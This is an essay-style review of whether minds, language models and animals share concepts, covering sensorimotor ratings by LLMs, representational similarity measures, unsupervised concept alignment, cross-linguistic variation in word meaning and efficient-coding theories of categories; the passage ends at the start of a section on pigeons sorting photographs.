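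Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. The same relation accounted for only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI had not made public. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model may not need images to make most of these gains.

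All of these questions test inferential knowledge. A person with no sense of smell could correctly rate how much people experience roses by smelling them. A model with perfect scores would have learned a great deal about human experience but still couldn't recognise a rose by its scent.

Researchers have since tested newer models, but with only part of this design. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, used the same kinds of ratings with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The correlation between its ratings and people's was no higher than 0.51 for any sense or part of the body, and was −0.08 for sight. GPT-3.5 did better on sight, although GPT-4o-mini can process images and GPT-3.5 cannot. The results evidently depend a good deal on the model and the test procedure.

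Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlations rose above 0.8 for seven of the 11 senses and parts of the body, and the lowest, for taste, was 0.56. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also improved the results for English words. Fine-tuning on questions and answers instead of ratings helped very little, so the model had not gained a general skill.

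The ratings gave the model no new experience of sight or touch, and ratings of some words aren't enough to show how people experience others. The model must have generalised from similarities it had already learned between words. So when an untuned model gives poor answers about the senses, its training data may still have contained much of the information it needed, and the model may just not have learned to use that information for this task.

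The strongest recent models still differ from people in what they associate with words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts, using 21 language models, including some of the most advanced. People often link such concepts to bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, although some models had internal features related to these aspects of experience.

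### Which parts of meaning language transmits

Language can convey most of a word's inferential meaning, including what kind of thing it names, how people feel about that thing and what follows from calling something by that name. It also conveys a good deal about appearance, especially features that a learner can infer from knowing what kind of thing it is. It is less reliable for colour and for how people use their bodies to interact with things. The studies of models probably underestimate how much information text contains, because fine-tuning drew out information that the original model had failed to use.

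How much language can teach a learner about what words refer to depends on what the learner already knows. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra from one sentence, but a learner with no grounded words, meaning words tied to things in the world, couldn't do so from any number of sentences, because it would have nothing to connect the description to. Adults can learn most of their words from language and still identify many of the things those words name because they already have other words and categories to build on.

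Wentworth's toddler can recognise an apple, and text alone doesn't supply that part of meaning. To study whether a learner can arrive at the category of apples by watching the world, we need learners that perceive the world.

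## What it means for two minds to share a meaning

A dog that fetches a ball, a child who says "ball" and a network that labels photographs of balls all pick out roughly the same objects. Whether they share a category depends on how much of their internal processing has to match. The fourth step of the language-learning argument relies only on people agreeing about what words refer to, while Wentworth's hopes for alignment depend on a closer match.

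### Four standards of sameness

Suppose Alice and Bob both use the word "apple". They could share its meaning in any of four senses, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. Same application: they apply the word to the same things.
2. Same similarities: they order pairs of things from most alike to least alike in the same way.
3. Translation: anyone who knew the state of Alice's concept could compute the state of Bob's, and the reverse.
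4. Same role: the concept plays the same part in their reasoning and actions.

Two minds can meet a later standard but fail an earlier one. Alice and Bob might both register the exact size of every fruit, which allows perfect translation, but still disagree about whether a crab apple is big enough to count as an apple.

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) distinguishes a concept's extent, the set of things it applies to, from its intent, the set of properties that define it. The application standard requires only the same extent, but even that is hard to establish, because nobody can check every case. Suppose Alice thinks a division is fair if everyone gets an equal share, and Bob thinks it is fair if shares are proportional to work. They call the same divisions fair as long as everyone works equally hard, and will discover their disagreement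 only when someone works harder than the others.

People who apply a word to the same things can still differ about which of those things are alike. Otsuka gives a simple formula for how far apart two things are in a mind that compares them by several properties:

distance between a and b = w₁ × |x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂ × |x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + …

Here x₁(a) is the value of the first property for a, and w₁ is the weight the mind gives to that property. Take redness and sweetness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that an apple scores 1 and 0.8, a tomato 1 and 0.2, and a green pear 0 and 0.8. If Alice gives redness a weight of 3 and sweetness a weight of 1, the apple is 0.6 from the tomato and 3 from the pear. If Bob reverses the weights, the apple is 1.8 from the tomato and 1 from the pear. They agree about which things are apples, but Alice finds an apple more like a tomato and Bob finds it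 more like a pear.

The same can happen with "fair". Alice and Bob might both call it fair to draw lots for a prize, to split it equally, or to divide it by hours worked. Alice finds the lottery and the equal split most alike, because neither depends on what people have done. Bob finds the equal split and the division by hours most alike, because neither depends on chance.

Two minds can agree about which things are similar even when one mind's state can't be translated into the other's. Suppose Bob notices only how fruit looks, while Alice also notices how sour it is but gives sourness little weight. They compare two apples that look identical, one sweet and one sour, and a pear of middling sourness. Both find the apples most alike and the pear equally different from each apple. But nobody could compute from Bob's state which apple is the sour one, because his state contains no information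 about sourness.

Translation also doesn't guarantee that a concept plays the same role in both minds. If Alice is allergic to apples, she moves away from an apple that Bob would reach for, although both may recognise apples in exactly the same way. A ruthless negotiator may judge what is fair as accurately as anyone, and use that judgement to work out how much he can take before the other side walks out. According to functional role semantics, a state has its content because of its place in the thinker's psychology, which *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes as a web of causal relationships. If that theory is right, the negotiator's concept of fairness differs from that of a person who wants to be fair.

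An experiment in which a child points at the right picture tests application, and so does a conversation in which two people agree on what "dog" refers to. Developers who wanted to aim an AI system at human concepts would need at least translation to find those concepts inside the system. They would also have to make sure the system used the concept of fairness differently than the negotiator does.

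### Networks with different units

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in the 1980s that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity. If a network has three units in its middle layer, each input produces three levels of activity, which locate a point in a three-dimensional space. Inputs that the network treats as similar produce points close together.

According to Churchland, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and his fellow philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this could not explain how two minds share a concept. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same, so we would first have to establish that a dimension of Alice's space means the same as a dimension of Bob's, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. The difficulty is easy to see in networks, where one may have five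 units and another eight, with no unit in the first corresponding to any in the second.

Churchland replied in 1998 that the dimensions don't have to match. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how the account changed: a point now got its content from its distances to the other points in the network, instead of from its position along each axis. Averaging all the points for a category gives the category's prototype, and lines between the prototypes form a solid shape. Two networks represent the categories alike if their shapes match, whichever way each one is turned. For corresponding lines AB in one shape and A′B′ in the other, Churchland gave the formula

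similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

This measure depends on size as well as shape. If one network's shape is identical to the other's but twice the size, every line contributes 1/3 and the similarity is only 0.67.

Churchland relied mainly on a different measure, from Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They present the same inputs to two networks, calculate the distance between every pair of resulting points within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. For m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. Rotating, reflecting, moving or enlarging a whole set of points leaves the correlation unchanged, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

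To test this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They likened networks that used different encodings of the samples to species with different eyes. Three encodings used readings of each sample at 12 wavelengths of light, written as decimals, as binary digits or as patterns spread over several units. A fourth gave only the sample's number in the list. They trained five networks on each encoding, each starting from different random connection strengths.

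Networks with the same encoding reached correlations above 0.87, and those with different encodings of the readings still reached correlations above 0.8. The correlations were somewhat lower when one network had learned from list numbers. Townsend reports that in a longer version of the study, published in 2000, networks with three to ten units in the middle layer also had correlations of about 0.9. Townsend repeated the full set of experiments and got similar results.

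This shows how to compare spaces with different dimensions, but the agreement may have had simpler causes than a shared understanding of colour. The decimal and spread-out encodings were almost perfectly correlated before training. Even the list numbers carried information about colour, because the list was sorted by colour. Every network also learned from the same five colour labels, so the experiment can't show that learners would find those groups without labels.

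Townsend also found that a high overall correlation can greatly overstate agreement. He trained networks to name the people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and the other of 15. Networks with 5 to 25 units in the middle layer named nearly all the photographs correctly, and their full lists of distances correlated at 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. But when he compared only the distances between the average points for each person, the correlation was 0.07 for both sets. The overall correlations were probably high because every network put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart. The networks had little in common in which people they placed near one another, so they met the application standard but not the similarity standard. In networks with 80 units, the distances between the averages correlated at about 0.8.

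Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Churchland answered the wrong question. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity level of a unit, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as how heavy something is. So a method that matches brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't necessarily match what the states mean. Suppose Alice compares things only by hardness, colour and weight, while Bob also compares them by how alive they are. Both put rocks in the same place on the three shared dimensions, but Bob considers rocks more alive than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that Alice and Bob have similar concepts of a rock.

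Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect this difference if the comparison included turtles, because it uses all of Bob's distances, not just the three dimensions he shares with Alice. But a correlation of, say, 0.8 doesn't determine how much two people can differ and still share a concept. For example, if Alice has beliefs about how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and Bob has never heard of Guadalajara, Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to decide how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

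They also doubt that similarity is enough. A person in a coma on their deathbed is much like a dead person, but isn't dead. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very like one without a tiger, but much of what minds are for is responding to the two differently. They argue similarly that a pattern of activity that makes a small brain flee may have no such effect once the same neurons are part of a larger brain, because its effect depends on what else those neurons are connected to.

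Fodor and Lepore seem right that the arrangement of states can't by itself determine what the states are about. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, the experimenters supplied that information, since they could match each state with the colour sample that produced it. This is a reasonable way to compare two minds in the same world, but it makes the similarity of networks a matter of degree and doesn't test how they use the concepts.

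### Measures of agreement

Brain researchers had the same difficulty as Churchland, because a model's units don't correspond one to one with the neurons or small brain regions that a scanner records. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this by comparing tables of similarities, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared lists of distances. Each table, or similarity matrix, has a row and a column for every item, and each cell shows how similarly the system treats two items. The score for two systems is the correlation between corresponding cells of their tables.

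Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two similarity matrices. It adjusts each matrix so that every row and column averages zero, then treats each as a single long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the linear version of CKA the de facto standard in machine learning.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most of the matrix. For each item i, it finds the k items closest to i in system A, N_A(i), and the k closest in system B, N_B(i), and measures how much the two sets overlap:

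score = average over all items of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The invented example below places five items on a line in each system, with k = 2.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 0 | pear, plum | plum, pear | 1 |
| pear | 1 | 3 | apple, plum | plum, apple | 1 |
| plum | 3 | 1 | pear, apple | apple, pear | 1 |
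| dog | 10 | 12 | cat, plum | cat, pear | 1/2 |
| cat | 12 | 10 | dog, plum | dog, pear | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 4, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. With k = 1, only the dog and the cat have the same nearest neighbour in both systems, and the score falls to 0.4. These scores need to be compared with chance. If the neighbours in B were random, the expected score would be k / (n − 1) for n items, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 1.

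The same example gives a high correlation of distances. The average distance across the ten pairs of items is 6.6 in each system. If we subtract 6.6 from both of a pair's distances and multiply the results, the products for all ten pairs add up to 134.4. The total would be 158.4 if the two lists of distances were identical, so the correlation is 134.4 / 158.4, or 0.85. CKA gives 0.87. Yet for the three fruits alone the correlation of distances is −1, because the pair of fruits closest together in A is the pair furthest apart in B. The overall correlation is still high because the large gap between fruit and animals outweighs the disagreement among the fruits.

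A score over many kinds of thing may therefore mostly reflect agreement about broad groups. CKA has a similar weakness, since the features that vary most across items dominate it. The nearest-neighbour score detects local disagreements but ignores everything further away, so two systems could get a perfect score even if their clusters were arranged completely differently. It also ignores how close the neighbours are.

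Comparing similarities can fail to show that one system lacks a feature the other has. For Alice and Bob's two apples and a pear, the distances correlate perfectly, although Bob's states contain no information about sourness. A researcher would test translation by fitting a rule that predicts one system's states from the other's, then trying it on new items. The researcher must do this in both directions, because Bob's states can be predicted from Alice's but not the reverse.

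Two systems can also have the same pattern of similarities for different reasons. If the reddest fruits in a bowl are always the sweetest, a system that measures only colour and one that measures only sugar can arrange the fruit identically. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers comparing primate brains with neural networks may have reached contradictory results because they drew wrong conclusions about mechanism from such comparisons. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing similarities pair by pair can't capture the overall shape of a space, and they use tools from topology to study that shape.

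None of these scores measures whether two systems use their concepts in the same way. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument of Fodor's to such scores. If a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, the state correlates with dogs and with some horses. The state could represent dogs, in which case the system mistook the horse for a dog, or it could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Correlation alone doesn't determine which. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on the state's function, including how other parts of the system use it. They recommend studying which parts of a network act on a given state and how this helps the network succeed at a task.

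### Matching concepts without a dictionary

All these measures assume that somebody has already matched the items, so that a researcher can compare the state an apple produces in Alice with the state an apple produces in Bob. But the relations among concepts may be distinctive enough that a researcher could match the items using those relations alone.

Suppose that in Alice's mind the distance from apple to pear is 2, from pear to dog 3, and from apple to dog 4. Bob has three concepts, X, Y and Z, and nobody knows what they are. The distance from X to Y is 2, from Y to Z 3, and from X to Z 4. There are six ways to pair the two sets of concepts, but only one preserves all the distances. X must be apple, Y pear and Z dog.

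In 2002 the psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky published an algorithm, ABSURDIST, that finds such pairings in larger and less exact systems. It assigns a numerical strength to every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. At each step it strengthens a pairing if other strong pairings are consistent with it, meaning that the distances in the two systems roughly agree, and weakens it if another strong pairing uses one of the same concepts. After many steps, usually one consistent set of pairings remains strong. In their simulations, relations within each system could be enough to find the right pairings, but they worked better when combined with some outside information about which concepts matched.

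Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether real text and images contain enough structure for this. They took word embeddings learned from a huge collection of web pages. For images, they used lists of the objects in each of about 9 million photographs and gave similar embeddings to objects that appear alongside similar objects. They then paired the words with the image concepts in many ways, with varying accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two similarity matrices for each pairing. If structure alone can identify the right pairing, more accurate pairings should have higher correlations.

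This hardly happened when there were few concepts. The table gives the correlation between a pairing's accuracy and how well it aligned the two matrices.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and alignment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

As the vocabulary grows, learning from labels takes more examples, but matching by structure becomes easier because each new concept gives the others one more relation that can distinguish them. The errors were also sensible, since swapping two concepts of the same type, such as two fruits, worsened the alignment by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different types, such as a pear and a violin.

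Adding sound recordings to text and images helped most when there were few concepts. Roads and Love measured how often a wrong pairing scored better than the right one, on a scale where 1 means never and 0 means always. For 10 concepts, text and images scored 0.50, so about half of the wrong pairings they sampled scored better than the right one. Adding the concepts learned from sound raised the score to 0.61. With 59 concepts, it raised the score only from 0.945 to 0.954.

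A child's first words seem to suit this method, even though there are few of them. Roads and Love found that for small sets, the words children learn earliest scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random words. In 2023 Kaarina Aho, Roads and Love reported simulations in which artificial learners used children's early concepts to match visual concepts with words, and got more than 85% of the matches right without supervision. Early concepts tend to have many close neighbours in meaning, which may be why they help. The simulations show that the information is available, but children may not use it. They may also learn these words early for other reasons, such as how often their parents say them.

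In Roads and Love's main experiment, people and programs had already labelled the objects in the photographs, so human categories were built into the image system from the start. This limitation matters for Wentworth's argument. Roads and Love also obtained a relatively high score with features that a network had learned from unlabelled pixels, but they still used existing categories to choose the pictures. They didn't search for the right pairing either. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 pairings and 30 allow about 2.7×10^32, so a learner would need an efficient way to search. Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm is an attempt at this for smaller systems.

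More computing power doesn't help if the structure is symmetrical. Suppose Alice's apple and pear were both exactly 4 from dog. Exchanging apple and pear would leave every distance unchanged, so two of the six pairings would fit Bob's concepts equally well. In general, any rearrangement of the concepts that preserves all their similarities produces another pairing with the same score. The circle of twelve hues has 24 equally good pairings. Even a near symmetry can cause mistakes when the two systems differ slightly. If foxes and rabbits have almost the same relations to everything else, small errors in either system can make the wrong pairing fit better.

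A few labels can resolve these ties. One label is enough to separate apple from pear. But if n concepts are all equally similar to one another, all n! pairings tie, and a learner needs n − 1 labels, almost one for every word.

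## How far speakers of different languages agree

The fourth step of the language-learning argument is that people have roughly the same candidate meanings, because they communicate successfully. Two people picking at random from the enormous number of possible rules Wentworth counts would almost never agree, so the inference is safe if "roughly" only means far better than chance. It is harder to say how close the match has to be.

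### What conversation can hide

Most conversations don't reveal small differences in what people mean by a word. If Alice asks for the cup and there are one cup and two plates on the table, Bob will pass the right thing even if he also calls bowls "cups". If he passes a bowl, she can correct him. People also talk mostly about typical cases. Suppose borderline vessels make up 20% of all vessels but come up in only 2% of conversations about cups, and Alice and Bob disagree about half of them. They then disagree about 10% of vessels but misunderstand each other in only 1% of those conversations.

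Their agreement may also come from the word itself. Alice and Bob learned "cup" from speakers of the same language, who corrected them when they used it oddly. Names can also help children form categories as well as label them. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) borrow Quine's image of bushes trimmed to the same outer shape although their branches grow differently inside.

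Speakers of different languages provide a better test because they haven't spent their lives correcting one another's use of words. If people sort the world in the same way before they learn any words, most languages should have words for the same categories.

### Colours, containers, animals and relatives

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add colour words in a fairly fixed order. The simplest systems distinguish only dark from light. A word for red comes next, then words for green and yellow, then blue, and then the rest. The World Color Survey later asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that colour categories have soft edges, and that speakers of one language often name large regions of colour inconsistently.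 Languages share a common pattern but differ in how many colours they name, even though their speakers have much the same eyes.

In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish to name 60 household containers and to sort them by similarity. The three groups sorted them in much the same way but grouped them quite differently by name. Ameel, Storms and colleagues found the same pattern among Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians. French speakers, for example, distinguish a *bouteille* from a *flacon*, but Dutch has no matching distinction. For furniture, English separates chairs from sofas by how many people they seat, while Chinese separates hard seats from upholstered ones.

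These speakers meet the similarity standard but not the application standard. This supports Wentworth's view that people notice the same patterns, but it is evidence against the idea that those patterns determine what the words will mean.

Names for living things look more promising for him, since animals come in kinds with real gaps between them. Berlin argued in 1992 that people in very different societies recognise many of the same basic groups of plants and animals because those groups stand out in nature. Terms for broader groups vary more. In 1984, Cecil Brown compared animal terms in 144 languages and proposed that a language first acquires words for fish, birds and snakes, in no particular order, and later adds words for mammals and for "wugs", a category of worms and small insects that has no English name. Critics objected that much of his data was too rough to support this sequence.

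In 1997 Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues compared American students with Itza' Maya, a people of the Guatemalan rainforest. Each group sorted the mammals of its own region into a taxonomy. Both taxonomies resembled the scientific one and departed from it in similar ways, but the Itza' made finer distinctions and paid more attention to ecology. The groups also differed in how they inferred facts about some animals from facts about others, and the Itza' again drew on ecological relations.

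Blurred perception can't explain why languages differ in their kinship terms, since people can tell their relatives apart. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, note that Vietnamese has different words for elder and younger siblings, and for an aunt depending on whether she is the elder or younger sister of the mother or the father. English speakers understand these distinctions and can express them in a phrase. Many speakers of a language that lacks a word for a category may therefore be able to attach a word to it at once, which limits what comparing vocabularies can establish about candidate meanings.

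### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia to compare 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages from ten families. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they found the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English and translated them into French. They then correlated the English words' similarities to "beautiful" with the translations' similarities to "beau", repeated the process starting from French, and averaged the two results. The closest English neighbours, "colourful", "love" and "delicate", had similarities of 0.51 to 0.55 to "beautiful", but their translations had similarities of only 0.20 to 0.32 to "beau", and differences like these lower the alignment between the two words.

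Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned most closely, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. Words for natural kinds, artifacts and common actions aligned much less closely.

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

These scores are better than they look, because Thompson and colleagues got an average of only 0.53 when they compared English with itself, using two different collections of text. The scores also correlated with bilinguals' ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, though only at 0.33.

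Words for numbers and relatives seem to score high because they form systems. English and Spanish both count in tens, so "five" and "ten" are related in almost the same way as their Spanish equivalents. A few properties, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives. People invented counting systems, so close alignment doesn't require people to find a category that already exists in the world. Danish has irregular words for some of its tens, built from multiples of 20, and these aligned less well with other languages than the rest of the Danish numbers did.

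If the world supplied the categories, words for things people can see and touch should align better across languages than abstract words. Studies disagree on whether they do. Thompson and colleagues found no such relationship, but Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and essays written in English by speakers of those languages. They also found that languages differ less in how words within one domain relate to one another than in how the domains relate. Fruit words, for example, might relate to one another in much the same way in two languages that connect fruit with quite different festivals.

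Both groups found that meanings vary with culture. Thompson and colleagues used 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how a society gets its food, to measure how similar 39 societies were. Languages of more similar societies had better-aligned words, even after the researchers accounted for geography and shared ancestry. These factors together explained about 36% of the variation. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, with no clear link for words about motion, emotion or thinking. Random errors in the embeddings couldn't produce this pattern.

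An earlier study by Hyejin Youn and colleagues found no such influence. They compared which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian. Thompson and colleagues also found no influence when they used that method, but it predicted people's translation ratings much less well than their own method did.

Still, embeddings learned from text reflect what people write about dogs, and people can write different things about the same animals. A French and an English speaker would presumably agree about nearly every animal that either calls a dog, despite a score of 0.37. Thompson and colleagues call their estimate of the differences conservative, because differences that don't appear in text could only lower the agreement. But text can also omit knowledge that people everywhere share, such as how a dog moves and what its fur feels like, which few people mention in an encyclopedia.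 The study is strong evidence that culture affects what people associate with a word, but much weaker evidence about which things they would apply it to.

Brain activity suggests that speakers of different languages share some concepts. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story showed activity in one common conceptual space. However, the story also gave them the same context, which may explain some of the agreement.

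### Different concepts behind the same word

People who speak the same language may not share concepts either. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarities among ten animals or ten politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

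A statistical model then sorted the people into groups with similar answers, favouring a small number of groups and allowing for inconsistency in each person's answers. With about 100 people for each word, it found between 5 and 13 variants of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues also applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, which suggested that the whole population might hold up to about 50 variants of some concepts. The probability that two people picked at random would share a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

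In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician. The model again found several variants of every concept. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but disagreed on whether seals are graceful.

The participants didn't realise how much they differed. For each similarity question, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The average guess was about two-thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. Speakers who assume they agree have little reason to check, so such differences can go unnoticed through years of conversation.

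Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. If a share p of a large group chooses one of two answers, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 50%, so the 33% can't be the simple rate at which pairs of people agreed. The variants don't depend on this figure, but they may reflect different understandings of "similar" rather than of the words being compared. People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or a chicken would still identify the same birds as penguins.

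Liu and colleagues studied how people vary in applying words. They had 253 people take turns adjusting the features of cartoon faces to make them look happy, sad or ambiguous, and 684 others rated the results. People disagreed more about whether an ambiguous face showed a positive or negative emotion, as expected near a border. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. People therefore seem to disagree about clear cases as well as borderline ones, although they can differ about how happy a face looks and still all call it happy.

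Speakers of the same language can also choose different names for the same object. Thompson and colleagues describe a picture-naming study in which every Spanish speaker called a clothes hanger "percha", while 77% of English speakers said "hanger" and only a third of Italians gave the most common Italian name. The Italians presumably all recognised the object but named it differently.

### How languages can differ and all be efficient

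Languages differ in how they group things under words, but they use only a small part of the possible groupings. No known language has one word for navy and scarlet and another for royal blue and crimson. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier proposed in 2012 that kinship systems balance being simple enough to learn and remember with being precise enough that listeners know who the speaker means. One word for all relatives would be simple but nearly useless, while a separate word for every relative would be precise but hard to learn. They measured complexity by the number of logical rules needed to define a language's kinship terms, and found that real systems come close to the best possible trade-offs.

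Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Naftali Tishby applied the same idea to colour, using a principle called the information bottleneck. In Zaslavsky and colleagues' version, an efficient language makes this quantity as small as possible:

complexity − β × accuracy = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the actual colour. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Complexity is therefore how much information the word contains about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how much information it gives a listener about the colour. The number β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

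In this example with invented numbers, people need to name four equally common shades: scarlet, crimson, navy and royal blue. A speaker who sees one shade assigns a 75% probability to that shade and 25% to the other shade of the same colour. The table compares four possible languages, with β set to 1.1.

| Words in the language | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Complexity − 1.1 × accuracy |
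|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| One for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and royal blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 0.69 |

The lowest score is best, so the best language is the one with words for red and blue. The third language also has two words, but the listener learns very little from them. A language with four words uses one more bit and gains only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because speakers are often unsure which red they are looking at. The four-word language becomes the best of the four only if β is above about 5.3.

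Zaslavsky and colleagues tested real languages using data from the World Color Survey and English, and replaced the invented probabilities with a standard model of human colour vision. For each language, they made 39 variants by shifting all its colour categories around the circle of hues, which keeps the categories' shapes but moves their borders. Ninety-three percent of the languages had better trade-offs than any of their variants. The best-fitting values of β were only slightly above 1, and small changes in β explained much of the variation between languages. As β rises, the optimal systems gain categories in an order that matches much of Berlin and Kay's sequence.

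In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues extended the method to 192 containers that 32 Dutch speakers and 30 French speakers had named. The table compares each language's distance from the optimum with the average distance for 10,000 artificial systems made by shuffling the containers among the names.

| Language | Distance from the optimum | Average for shuffled systems |
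|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| French | 0.18 | 0.31 |

No shuffled system did better than the real one. But shuffling puts unlike things under the same name, as in the scarlet-and-navy language, so this test is easier to pass than one that shifts the colours. The evidence is also limited because Dutch and French are closely related. For animals, a series of optimal systems reproduced parts of Brown's sequence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports that researchers have also found personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense to be close to the optimum.

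Kinship terms show how much the results depend on how researchers measure simplicity. If people mention elder brothers, younger brothers, elder sisters and younger sisters equally often, the words "brother" and "sister" together carry one bit of information, and so does a pair of words meaning "elder sibling" and "younger sibling". An odd pair meaning "elder brother or younger sister" and "younger brother or elder sister" would also carry one bit. Because speakers know which sibling they mean, all three pairs have the same complexity and the same accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that when speakers can tell the relatives apart and listeners interpret the words as well as possible, every system lies exactly on the optimal curve, so being on the curve doesn't distinguish one system from another. Kemp and Regier's rules do exclude the odd pair, because defining it takes more of them, but Le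 and colleagues object that those rules aren't based on empirical data.

They also question the assumption that people everywhere need to talk about the same relatives equally often. They counted phrases such as "my mother" in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese texts to calculate how often speakers of each language need to mention each relative. The three European languages had a similar balance between simplicity and precision, while Vietnamese was simpler relative to its speakers' needs and less precise.

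If the efficiency account is right, there are many good category systems. The best system changes with β, and would also change with what people need to talk about. Even with both fixed, "brother" and "sister" are no more efficient than words for elder and younger siblings. The account also assumes that people share a sense of similarity. The colour model has human vision built in, and the container model uses similarity judgements by Dutch speakers, so neither can explain why people see the same similarities or predict which categories a creature with different eyes would name.

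Wentworth has a good reply to the differences between languages. Any healthy child can learn any language, so children in Hanoi and London must start out able to acquire the same categories, including elder sister, sister and sibling. Languages would then differ in which meanings they use from a set of candidates common to everyone. Bilingual adults show some of the same flexibility. In the container study, 30 bilinguals named the objects once in Dutch and once in French. Their two naming systems were more alike than those of people who spoke only one of the languages, but they remained distinct and were about equally efficient.

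The reply saves the fourth step but makes the third harder. A set of candidate categories that serves every language must include many that overlap, such as the English and Chinese ways of dividing up seats, and a learner who hears one armchair named can't tell which of them the local language uses. This problem mostly doesn't arise for apples and dogs, because most languages draw the boundaries of those categories in nearly the same place.

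## Categories and word learning in animals

People in Hanoi and London may agree about which animals are dogs simply because they have the same kind of brain. In the fifth step of his argument, Wentworth looks beyond human brains and claims that dogs can learn roughly the same meanings as people. An experiment could support this by showing that an animal can learn to sort things by a human category when rewarded, that it groups things that way without training, or that it applies a word it has learned to the same new things as people would. Untrained grouping matters most to Wentworth, who thinks the category comes before the label, but most of the evidence comes from trained animals.

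### Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck a key only when a picture showed people. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) extended this to trees, water and one particular woman. Each of 11 hungry pigeons worked on one category and saw 80 colour slides a day, about half of them containing an example. If the slide did contain one, pecking sometimes brought food. Otherwise it brought none and could keep the slide on the screen longer.

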